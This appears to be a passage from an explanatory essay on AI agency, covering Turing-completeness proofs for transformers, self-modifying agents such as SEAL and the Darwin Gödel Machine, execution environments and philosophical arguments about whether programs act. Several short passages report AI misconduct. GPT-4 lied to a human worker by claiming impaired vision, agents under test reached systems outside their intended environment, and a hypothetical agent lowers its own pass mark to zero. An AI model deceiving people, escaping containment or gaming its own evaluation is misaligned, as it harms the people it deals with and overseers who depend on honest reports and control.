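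To imitate a Turing machine, the queue has to track the machine's position on the tape, which is marked with brackets below. Three rules are enough to move the mark one place to the left. If neither of the two symbols is marked, copy the first. If the second is marked, copy the first and mark it. If the first is marked, copy it without the mark.

| Step | First two symbols | Added at the back | Queue afterwards |
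| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | A B (C) D |
| 1 | A B | A | B (C) D A |
| 2 | B (C) | (B) | (C) D A (B) |
| 3 | (C) D | C | D A (B) C |

The queue is now A (B) C D, read as a circle starting at A. One more step would copy D to the back and restore the original order.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. The model can change a symbol based on the one after it, but by the time it reaches the later symbol, the earlier one has gone to the back. Information therefore travels only to the left, and the mark has to go left around the queue to reach its right-hand neighbour. Schuurmans and colleagues do this with two signals that circle the queue at different speeds until the slow one arrives at the correct position. With a queue of 100 symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes 200 runs of the model if the machine moves left, and 980,400 if it moves right.

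For the same small universal machine, the construction needs 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each symbol consists of a tape symbol, possibly a machine state, and possibly one of the signals. The researchers put all the rules into a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, set the model to give the same answer every time, and tested it on all 2,027 cases. It applied every rule correctly, which completes the proof.

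Universality depends on 16 of the 2,027 rules, which add two symbols to the queue instead of one. If every step deleted one symbol and added one, the queue would never change length. The system could then use only the space its input takes up, so it would be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton. The 16 rules apply when the imitated machine reaches the end marker of its tape. The model replaces the marker with a blank square and a new marker, which makes the queue one symbol longer. It can repeat this as often as necessary to provide the extra squares that a Turing machine needs.

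The proof in the 2024 paper requires much less of a language model than the title suggests. A table that lists the right output for each pair of symbols could replace the model, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such simple statistical models can also imitate any Turing machine. The universality comes from the loop and from a queue that can grow without limit, which the model does not provide. The proof also adds new symbols at the back of a long input, whereas people normally add them straight after the text the model has just processed. The researchers concede that this "might seem peculiar".

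### One fixed system or a growing family

In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that many proofs that transformers are Turing-complete provide a different transformer for each length of input. This is because the proofs assume that the context window or the precision grows with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about written steps is of this kind. It correctly describes how much window and precision a problem requires, but it doesn't show that a model with a fixed window is Turing-complete.

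Cui and colleagues divide a single fixed system into three parts: a transformer with fixed weights, window and precision; a rule for choosing the next token from the transformer's scores; and a context manager, which decides what text goes into the window at each step. Even with the same transformer, what the system can compute depends on the context manager.

| Context management | What the system can do at most |
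| --- | --- |
| Replace old text with a short summary | Only what a finite automaton can do |
| Put each new token at the back of a queue | As much as a linear bounded automaton |
| Put one or two tokens at the back of a queue | As much as a Turing machine |
| Read and write an unlimited memory | As much as a Turing machine |

The first row follows from the pigeonhole principle. A window of fixed size can hold only finitely many different summaries, so some long inputs that differ must produce the same summary. A system with such a window can't reliably tell whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal, or whether a long addition is correct.

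Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use summaries of this kind when their windows fill up. They can also write files and read them again later, so using summaries doesn't make them finite automata in practice. A summary fails more often because it leaves out a detail that turns out to matter than because the agent has run out of different summaries, since a window of thousands of tokens has so many possible contents.

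The question also becomes trivial if the context manager lets the model run Python programs that have enough memory. As Cui and colleagues point out, the system is then Turing-complete whatever the transformer is like. People who call an agent Turing-complete may therefore be describing its tools. For the argument about agency, this moves the limit away from the weights. Programmers and administrators decide whether an agent may write files, so the class of machine it belongs to depends mainly on them, and they can change it without retraining the model.

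Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, draw a similar division by studying arithmetic. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes intermediate steps. This is because the numbers that encode a token's position start to repeat in very long texts, and tiny attention weights round to zero.

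More precision helps less than one might expect. If somebody changes one token before the last in a text of n tokens, the scores for the next token change by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the transformer. As n grows, this shrinks towards zero. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit usually changes the answer. A model that has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin will therefore fail once the expression is long enough, even with infinite precision. Whether it could succeed with ever smaller margins remains an open question.

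An agent avoids the problem by processing only part of the calculation at a time. Qiao and colleagues describe a design in which one transformer decides what to do next, a second carries it out, and simple tools read and update a memory. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent of this type that gives the same outputs, using transformers with finite precision. A single agent built from a universal Turing machine can run any program, as long as its memory can keep growing.

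### From possible to reliable

These proofs assume that every step is correct. Suppose instead that an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes. It would complete 30 steps without an error in about 74 per cent of attempts, and 1,000 steps almost never. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.93 per cent of the time. In the queue with 100 symbols, an error rate of one in a million steps would still spoil about three in five of the moves to the right.

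Qiao and colleagues tested how much an external memory helps on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between one and 30 operators. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and answered in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the same model worked as an agent. It chose one operation and computed it in a separate request, and a tool then wrote the result back into the expression. The tool did no arithmetic and gave no hints.

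On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the model alone by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Across all lengths, GLM4.5-air scored 73 per cent alone and 83 per cent as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but formatting failures, such as an answer cut off at the length limit, rose from 11 to 90 because the agent made many more requests and each could fail this way. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better than the model alone, or worse.

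Expressions with thirty operators are far shorter than those the theorems apply to, and a large enough transformer could compute them. So the failures show limits of the particular models tested, which are small or somewhat dated. The experiment is better evidence about how to organise a long calculation than about what transformers can't compute.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides evidence on longer and more varied tasks. It estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

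That last figure is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A task that takes a person 16 hours may not involve many steps for a computer, and a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to leave unattended. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that a bounded pass limits agents to short or simple work. The models' weights did not change during the tasks.

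The universality proofs don't explain such results either. In some, researchers choose the weights by hand, and in others they supply every rule in the prompt. Training has to find suitable weights from examples, and a transformer that could represent a method may instead learn a shortcut that works only on cases like those it has seen. Qiao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a limit on the number of ways a transformer may write out its working, training has zero probability of producing one that is right about arithmetic expressions of every length. A trained transformer might still be right about every expression anyone ever gives it.

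Functional agency depends much more on this kind of practical success than on universality. The table of symbol pairs can run any program when connected to a growing queue, but it is no better than a thermostat at choosing actions that achieve a goal.

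## Learned systems that change their own states, weights and code

The language models in METR's tests kept the same weights however long they worked. Other learned systems change their weights during use, and some rewrite the program that runs them. These systems are the most direct evidence against the idea that a computer can only do what its programmers originally put into it. They differ in how much they change and in who decides which changes to keep.

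Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes the rules that produce a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that alter those rules, and the criteria for keeping an alteration. In a spam filter, for instance, the rules are the weights it gives words such as "prize" and "invoice". The mechanism is the procedure that adjusts those weights nightly, and the criterion is how few messages the user has to move to another folder.

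| What the system changes | Koch's term | Human example | Machine example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only its passing state | Fixed | A reflex, over a few seconds | An automaton with an unchanging table |
| A local rule | Local | Learning that a bell means food | Updating weights, if the updating procedure belongs to the system |
| A control rule or a mechanism of change | Structural | Realising that cards now have to be sorted by shape, not colour | A system that searches for a better design for itself |
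| A criterion | Evaluative | A change in what someone values (not clearly established) | None that everyone accepts |

The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeats the step

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and L for the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the step moves the weights in the opposite direction by a small amount set by η. A separate program, the optimiser, usually does this, so whether the system changes itself depends on whether it includes the optimiser. Koch warns that including the optimiser only changes what we are describing. For example, a car doesn't repair itself, even though the car and its mechanic together form a system that does.

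How deep a change goes does not depend on whether the system represents what it is changing. Gradient descent can alter billions of weights without any such representation. Koch calls a change reflexive only if a representation of its target or mechanism helps cause it, as when a person notices that a study method isn't working and drops it.

### Activations

If a prompt contains "lamp → pmal, stone → enots, river →", a capable language model will probably continue with "revir", although nobody trained it on this list. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text, but not its weights. If the examples drop out of the context window, the model no longer reverses "river".

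By Koch's classification, this is a change of state under fixed rules. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction based on how long a change lasts. They use "scaffold" to mean everything in an agent except the model, including the prompts, memory and tools. A plan that the agent discards at the end of a task is temporary state, but a note that it saves and consults a month later changes the scaffold, and therefore the agent, even though the weights stay the same.

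An agent with fixed weights can therefore make lasting changes to itself by writing files. The line between temporary state and part of the agent is also partly a matter of convention, because the same sentence may be either, depending on whether the surrounding software deletes it.

### Weights

A fast-weight network removes the sharp division between activations and weights. Schmidhuber introduced such networks in the early 1990s. One network, whose weights change slowly through ordinary training, reads the input and produces instructions for changing the weights of another network at every step. In the simplest version, the instructions are two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the fast weights W change by

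W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

The term v_t k_tᵀ is an outer product, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. With lists of two numbers, two steps might look like this:

| Step | Key | Value | First row of W | Second row of W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 5) | 3, 2 | 1, 5 |

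To look something up, the network multiplies W by a query. After the first step, the query (0, 1) gives (0, 0), because nothing is stored under that key. After the second step, it gives (2, 5), and the query (1, 0) still gives (3, 1). The network's response to (0, 1) changed because its weights changed, without an optimiser running. The table has limited room, so a third key would have to overlap with the first two, and the stored values would start to mix.

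We could get the same answers without fast weights by keeping the keys and values in a list. For each query, we would multiply each value by a score for how well its key matches the query, then add up the results. For the query (1, 0), this gives 1 × (3, 1) + 0 × (2, 5), which is (3, 1) again. This method is a simple form of attention, so Ren and colleagues describe in-context learning as a way of producing temporary, context-dependent changes in weights. The two methods are exactly equivalent only for this simple form, since ordinary transformers also rescale the scores so that they add up to one. Still, "the weights changed" and "only the state changed" can be two descriptions of one calculation, so a system's agency could hardly depend on which we choose.

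Test-time training trains a model by gradient descent while it is in use. Given a puzzle and a few solved examples, the software makes extra examples, perhaps by rotating or mirroring the originals, and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. The changes to the model are temporary. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built on this method with SEAL, a system that gives the model some control over its own training.

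In SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which is a piece of training material and sometimes also a choice of training settings. In one experiment, the researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, to absorb short factual passages so that it could answer questions without seeing them. Each round went as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it.
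2. For each list, gradient descent trains a copy of the model on the passage and the statements. (To save computation, it adjusts a small set of added weights.)
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The model trains on the list whose copy scored best, which makes it more likely to write similar lists in future.

Step 2 changes the model's knowledge, and step 4 changes how it generates later self-edits. Because the model keeps changing, a self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues always scored self-edits on the current version. After two rounds with 50 passages each, they tested the model on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

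| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passages alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the original model's statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passages and the SEAL model's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passages alone achieved almost nothing, but training on the model's own restatements of them helped a good deal. Learning to write better restatements added another 7.3 percentage points with single passages, but only 2.8 with 200 passages at once. With 200 passages, then, most of the gain came from the researchers' prompt, which told the model to "List several implications", and less from what the model had learned about writing restatements.

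The second experiment used visual puzzles and an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model wrote each self-edit by choosing from a set of ready-made tools, such as flipping the puzzle or changing the learning rate. After training on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 72.5 per cent of these edits led to a correct answer. Without the earlier training, 20 per cent did. A human-designed configuration solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that this kind of configuration could solve.

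As SEAL learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages also gradually fell. Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and each passage needed a set of questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, so people would no longer have to supply them.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself, including by changing the software around the model. Such a wide range is hard to search and test, so in the paper's experiments, as in SEAL's, the model supplies only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

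### Code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected future reward. For almost all real programs, such proofs are impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

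1. Select a parent from the archive of agents produced so far. High scores make selection more likely, and having many children already makes it less likely.
2. The parent examines records of its own failures on a benchmark, proposes one new feature and edits a copy of its code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

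Self-improvement is a programming task here, so an agent that gets better at repairing programs should also get better at improving itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks the system used to select agents, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The gap suggests that part of the gain on the 50 tasks came from selecting agents that happened to suit them.

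The changes were mostly ones a human programmer might make. The original tool could only display or replace whole files, while later agents could view particular lines and replace a given piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These features helped with other models too. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the run, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the best one scored 59.5 per cent.

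Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, so the improved agents were better at improving agents. Without an archive, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

The language model itself never changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because of the cost. Even without retraining the model, one run took about two weeks.

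The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed routine for turning an agent's failures into an instruction for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that routine part of the code that agents can edit. This matters most outside programming, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code. Their system gave later agents a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. An improvement procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots was still useful for marking mathematics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

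In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) also let the evaluators change. Their system improves both agents that write code and agents that review it. During each period, one reviewer stays frozen, and its judgements help decide which coders to develop. Meanwhile, the system tests rival reviewers on code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. In the basic version, the best rival replaces the frozen reviewer at the end of the period if it scores higher on that test. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers would not be comparable.

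The test only estimates each reviewer's true score, so a worse reviewer may sometimes replace a better one. If every estimate is within η of the true score, the new reviewer can be at most 2η worse than the old one. For example, if the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, the new reviewer's true score can be at most four points lower.

Iacob and colleagues ran their main programming experiment on the DeepSWE benchmark with GPT-6 Astra, the model that led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. They compared the agent their search produced with one from a similar search that used fixed evaluators, and with the same model in a simple standard agent. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and none of the tasks was used in the search.

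| Reasoning effort | Standard agent | Search with fixed evaluators | Search with changing reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The advantage over the standard agent shrinks from 13.3 points to 2.7 as the model reasons more. Much of what the search found therefore seems to substitute for reasoning the model could do itself if given more time.

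The same method can work where no benchmark exists. For scientific papers, the system developed writers and reviewers together, and a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8 per cent for the baseline. (The judges were AI systems too, so this is weaker evidence than passing a program's tests.)

In one sense, this system revises its own criterion, because the reviewers are criteria for the coders and the system replaces them without human approval. But it replaces them according to a further criterion. In the basic version, that criterion is agreement with a fixed set of human decisions or test results, and it doesn't change. In the experiments on DeepSWE and on scientific papers, it did change, because after a replacement, later candidates also earned credit for rejecting AI-generated work that the displaced reviewer had accepted. However, the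 researchers had written the rule for that change beforehand. Koch had already set aside such cases, in which a criterion changes under the control of designers or of a higher criterion that stays fixed.

### AI systems that work on their successors

If we treat a whole company as the system, the same loop includes the training of new models. Developers have begun to publish figures for how much of this work their models do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

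Anthropic measured both figures itself and notes that its own models made the ratings behind the second. The share of code a model writes also doesn't measure its share of the research, since a model could write nearly all the lines of a program whose purpose and design a person had set out in one paragraph.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

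A company whose models help build better models is a self-modifying system in Koch's sense, but that doesn't mean any one model is. A Claude model that writes part of the training code for its successor doesn't change its own weights by doing so, and the company also includes several thousand people.

### Do the goals always come from outside?

In each of the experimental systems, people set the standard of success.

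| System | What changes | What stays fixed, and who set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | Activations | The weights (developers, through training); the examples (the user) |
| Fast weights | One network's weights | The update rule and the training objective (researchers) |
| Test-time training | The weights, for one task | The optimiser and the loss (researchers) |
| SEAL | The weights, including how the model writes self-edits | The questions, the reward and the optimiser (researchers) |
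| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model (its developer); the benchmark, the choice of parents and the archive rules (researchers) |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improvement procedure | The language model (its developer); the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents (researchers) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents' code, including the reviewers' | The language model (its developer); the reference answers, the rule for replacing reviewers and the scoring software (researchers) |

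In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on the user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules.

This record fits the claim that a machine's goals always come from outside, but the researchers also had practical reasons for working this way. They could not have compared the first agent with the eightieth if the test had changed in between. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the method of choosing parents fixed to isolate the effect of the other changes. They also report early results from an experiment in which the system could improve that method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future work change the tasks along with the agents. So the table shows how people have designed such systems so far, for reasons that don't apply to every possible design.

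Nothing in computability theory prevents a program from changing its own criterion. If the pass mark is stored in a file that the agent may edit, one line of code can lower it from 50 to 0. The agent would then pass every test and have no reason to improve. The difficulty is explaining why one new criterion would be better than another, which Koch calls the evaluative lock. If the new criterion is chosen using the old one, the old one still determines the result. If it is chosen using some further criterion, the same question arises about that further criterion.

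People face the same difficulty. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about experiences that change what a person cares about in ways they could not have predicted. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A person can judge the choice beforehand only by their present values, but will later judge it by their new ones. Koch finds no clear case of a person or an artificial system deliberately revising its ultimate criterion. If agency required such a revision, people might not have agency either.

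Someone who accepts all this can still argue that a person's first values come from being a living creature with needs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's came from a benchmark supplied from outside. This is a constitutive claim about where a goal must come from to be a system's own. More self-modification would not settle it, since an agent could rewrite all its code to pursue someone else's goal. But these systems have more functional agency than a model that never changes, because they learn from their results.

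### Does a system need a description of itself?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a system must contain a usable description of itself to have full control over its own modification, which they call complete directed self-modification. A system has this ability if, for any part of its source code and any new text, it can work out and make the edit that puts the text there, leave everything else unchanged, and keep the same ability afterwards.

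The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the system is self-contained, so nothing outside supplies it with its own code. The second is that the edits are directed, meaning that the system computes them from its code and inputs. This second assumption excludes random mutations and changes made by anyone else.

The proof begins with an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system must be able to reproduce its entire code, symbol for symbol. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would be as long as the whole. The system must therefore store a description of the code and the machinery to rebuild the code from it.

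A short instruction in English shows how this is possible:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line. They write the quoted words twice, once without quotation marks and once with them, so the line does not need to contain a full copy of itself. Programs that print their own code work the same way, as did von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself.

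The first step of the proof also seems to assume that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete successor. Systems in the formal model do this, but a program on a stored-program computer can overwrite one cell of memory and leave the rest unchanged, as the three-cell machine did when the letter B changed the rule for A. The program doesn't need to be able to write out the other cells, and it doesn't have to write anything to make an edit that changes nothing.

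The assumption of self-containment is also restrictive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read their own code by opening the files that contain it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang count this access as outside help on which the resulting changes depend, so the theorem does not apply. Yet any stored-program computer can read its instructions as data. Whether the description of the code counts as part of the program or as a separate file again depends on where we draw the boundary.

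Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that a reward from an outside judge can help a system choose between edits, but can't replace access to the code it needs to make them. The theorem therefore applies with or without an external reward. However, they hold that a system must contain its own criterion for choosing edits to be fully autonomous, rather than rely on an outside judge.

No program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it would perform well enough. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid the problem by having the internal evaluator simulate each successor for only a limited number of steps. They add that using an outside judge also avoids it.

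Undecidability is no reason to require an outside judge, however. The benchmark for the Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the problem because it has a finite number of tasks and a time limit, and a program could run the same test on its own successors. There may be a practical reason to use an outside judge, since Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite evidence from 2024 that language models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

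They also prove that a system with the architecture they describe can eventually turn into any program. (By Lu's closure result, it still cannot decide any question that a fixed program with the same resources could not.) In the proof, the system goes through all possible texts until it reaches the right one, so the proof does not show what would happen in practice. The result does imply that such a program could rewrite any goal, rule or criterion written inside it, and that only a barrier the program cannot alter can guarantee that these stay fixed. The benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed fixed because the agents did not have permission to edit it.

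Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improvement can continue indefinitely only above an "introspection threshold", where a system can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They don't think anyone has shown that current language models are above it. A model has no access to its own weights while it runs, and they would not fit into its context window. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models know their own behaviour better than an outside observer could. The agents that rewrite their code improved considerably even though they have a description of only the scaffold, not the model. Partial self-knowledge is therefore enough for some progress.

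People also have only partial self-knowledge. Koch points out that they can often describe their aims and strategies but have little access to the brain processes that carry them out. He adds that a complete map of someone's brain would not enable that person to change a chosen synapse. People's descriptions of themselves can also be wrong. In 2005 experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. People therefore lack the ability for complete directed self-modification, and neither sense of agency requires it.

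## Programs that others start, copy and stop

The agents that rewrote their own code could not edit the benchmark used to evaluate them, because the software that ran them did not give them permission. Every running program depends on its execution environment for permissions, and that environment also handles the program's input and output.

### How an execution environment holds a program

When a user starts a program, the operating system copies its instructions from a file into memory and creates a process. Each time the process accesses memory, the processor translates the address it uses into a physical location, using a table that the operating system maintains. If the table has no entry for an address, the access fails and the operating system takes over. One process normally can't read another's memory, because none of its addresses translate to that memory.

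The operating system also divides processor time among processes. A hardware timer interrupts the processor many times a second, and each time the operating system can save the running process's registers and load another's. When the first process gets its next turn, it continues at the instruction it had reached. Its own memory contains no record of the gap. It could detect the gap by reading a clock, but the operating system usually supplies the time too.

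To read a file or send a message, a process puts a request in its registers and executes a special instruction that transfers control to the operating system. The operating system checks the permissions, carries out or refuses the request, and returns a result. The process can check whether that result is true only by comparing it with other results that also come through the operating system.

Programmers can pause or copy a running program by saving the machine's state. Once the stored-program machine that added 7 and 5 has written 12 into cell 101, its program counter contains 21. A record of every register and memory cell at that moment, called a snapshot or checkpoint, contains everything that determines what the machine does next, apart from new input. Programmers can switch the machine off, load the snapshot a year later and let the machine continue from cell 21. If they load it into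 two machines, both will continue from cell 21 with an equal claim to be the original. If something goes wrong, they can load the snapshot again, and the machine will have no trace of what happened after it was taken.

A language model retains nothing between rounds, so a snapshot of a language-model agent needs only the weights, the surrounding program, the text so far and any files the agent has written. Deleting those files can destroy months of accumulated context. Foster points out that operating systems cannot take this loss into account, because in them termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed".

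Snapshots work because software is separate from hardware. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, places the boundary at the instruction set, a specification of the operations that every processor of a given type can perform. Processors that differ in speed, size and wiring can run the same program if they implement the same instruction set. The bits in a snapshot are therefore enough to continue the program on another such processor. In contrast, what a nerve cell does next depends on the shape and chemistry of that cell and its connections, which no other brain duplicates.

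| Intervention | Running program | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Exact, for any length of time | Anaesthesia or hibernation, while the body keeps working |
| Copy | Exact, including everything it has learned | Twins or clones share genes but not memories |
| Return to an earlier state | Load the snapshot | No known method |
| Change one memory | Overwrite the right cells, if someone can find them | Suggestion, with uncertain results |
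| End | Reversible if a snapshot exists | Irreversible |

How well an environment confines a program depends on settings that people can get wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an Anthropic disclosure covered by Anadolu Agency reported that agents under test had reached systems outside their intended environment.

### The Start Button Problem

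In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that nothing a program does is really an action, because somebody has to activate it. He begins with a 2023 test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. With some suggestions from the testers, the model got a worker on an online platform to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Nobody had told it to lie, which raises the question of whether the lie was something the machine did.

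Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about an automated car factory. A person presses a start button at the beginning of each production cycle, and the robots do everything else. One day a part is missing. The robots change the design, make a substitute from other parts and produce a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots were executing a program that had provided for adaptation from the beginning, so they did not decide to adapt. The conclusion would be the same if the factory could make any object, because somebody would still have to press the button and name the object.

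Animals respond to triggers too, but Calderonio argues that an animal will also act without one, whereas an algorithm "will not display any kind of behaviour" until something outside activates it. An alarm clock may wake a person every morning, but the person can still stay in bed, while the factory has to start when someone presses its start button.

A program does nothing until it is started, and a chatbot waits for a prompt, but some running programs act without prompting. Foster mentions daemons, which do this in the background. Somebody could also start an agent once, with the address of one web page and an instruction to follow news about volcanoes. The agent would read the page, choose a link, make notes and set a timer for its next search. After a month, it would have chosen every page it had read except the first, partly based on its own notes. Other people would have written those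 pages, but animals don't create what they see either.

Somebody had to start the agent, but no animal started itself either, and Calderonio does not conclude that being conceived by their parents makes children unable to act. He says that children gradually leave their parents' control, while an AI system will always need to be activated again unless "a radically new digital architecture" appears. But a loop and a timer can supply that activation without a new architecture. Calderonio's factory stops after each car because he described it that way, and a chatbot waits for its user because the program around the model is written to wait.

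A running program can also ignore some commands. On Unix-like operating systems, for example, an administrator can send a process a termination signal that the process can ignore. A second kind of signal ends the process regardless of its code. The operating system's designers decided which signals a program can ignore.

Selecting inputs doesn't establish much agency by itself. A program that always opens the first unvisited link selects its inputs, but it is hardly more of an agent than a thermostat. The volcano agent is more of an agent because its choices depend on what it has found so far and on a goal, although that goal came from the person who started it.

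Calderonio relies on this point about goals when he considers a program with a rule that lets it refuse commands at random. He replies that such a refusal would express the will of the programmer who wrote the rule. That might be right, but it would be equally right about a program that had always been running and never needed to be started. His objection depends on where the program's purposes came from, not on whether someone started it.

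He also wants to show that whoever presses the button is responsible for what follows, which may well be true but does not require the machine to be incapable of action. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though the bite is the dog's action.

### Persisting without doing anything

A second argument starts from the fact that programs usually don't have to do anything to stay in existence. A file can sit on a disk for ten years and then run as before, while an animal that stops breathing dies within minutes. If a program will persist whatever it does, it is hard to see how its actions could matter to it.

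The usual reply is that organisms also depend on conditions they did not make. Animals need oxygen that plants and algae produce. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a device that other people built and her doctors can reprogram, and nobody thinks she is less of an agent for it. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Bryson describes autonomy as a continuum. She gives the example of nations, none of which fully controls what happens within its borders, and says that even sovereignty involves nations depending sufficiently on each other. She nevertheless calls systems built on language models "by no means autonomous".

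Mutual dependence distinguishes nations from programs. Two countries that trade can each punish the other for bad behaviour, but a process can rarely withhold anything its operating system needs. Infants and hospital patients depend on others in a similarly one-sided way and are still agents, so even extreme dependence does not exclude agency.

This reply doesn't answer the original point about effort, because the patient's body is still working to keep itself alive. A dormant seed is a better counterexample. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date seed that was about 2,000 years old. A dry seed does almost nothing to persist, much like a file on a disk, and neither is acting in that state. The fair comparison is between a growing plant and a running program.

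A plant has to keep repairing itself, whereas most processes keep running because the operating system lets them. But engineers can make a program's continued operation depend on what it does. Many small computers in cars and industrial machines contain a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the device unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals. Similarly, an agent that had to pay for its own server would stop if it ran out of money. Engineers could easily remove these conditions, whereas nobody can exempt a bacterium from needing energy. Whether that difference matters depends on whether an agent has to produce itself.

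### An agent that its environment computes

A process depends on its operating system for more than resources, because every step of the process runs on hardware it does not control. Orseau and Ring (2012) built this situation into a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

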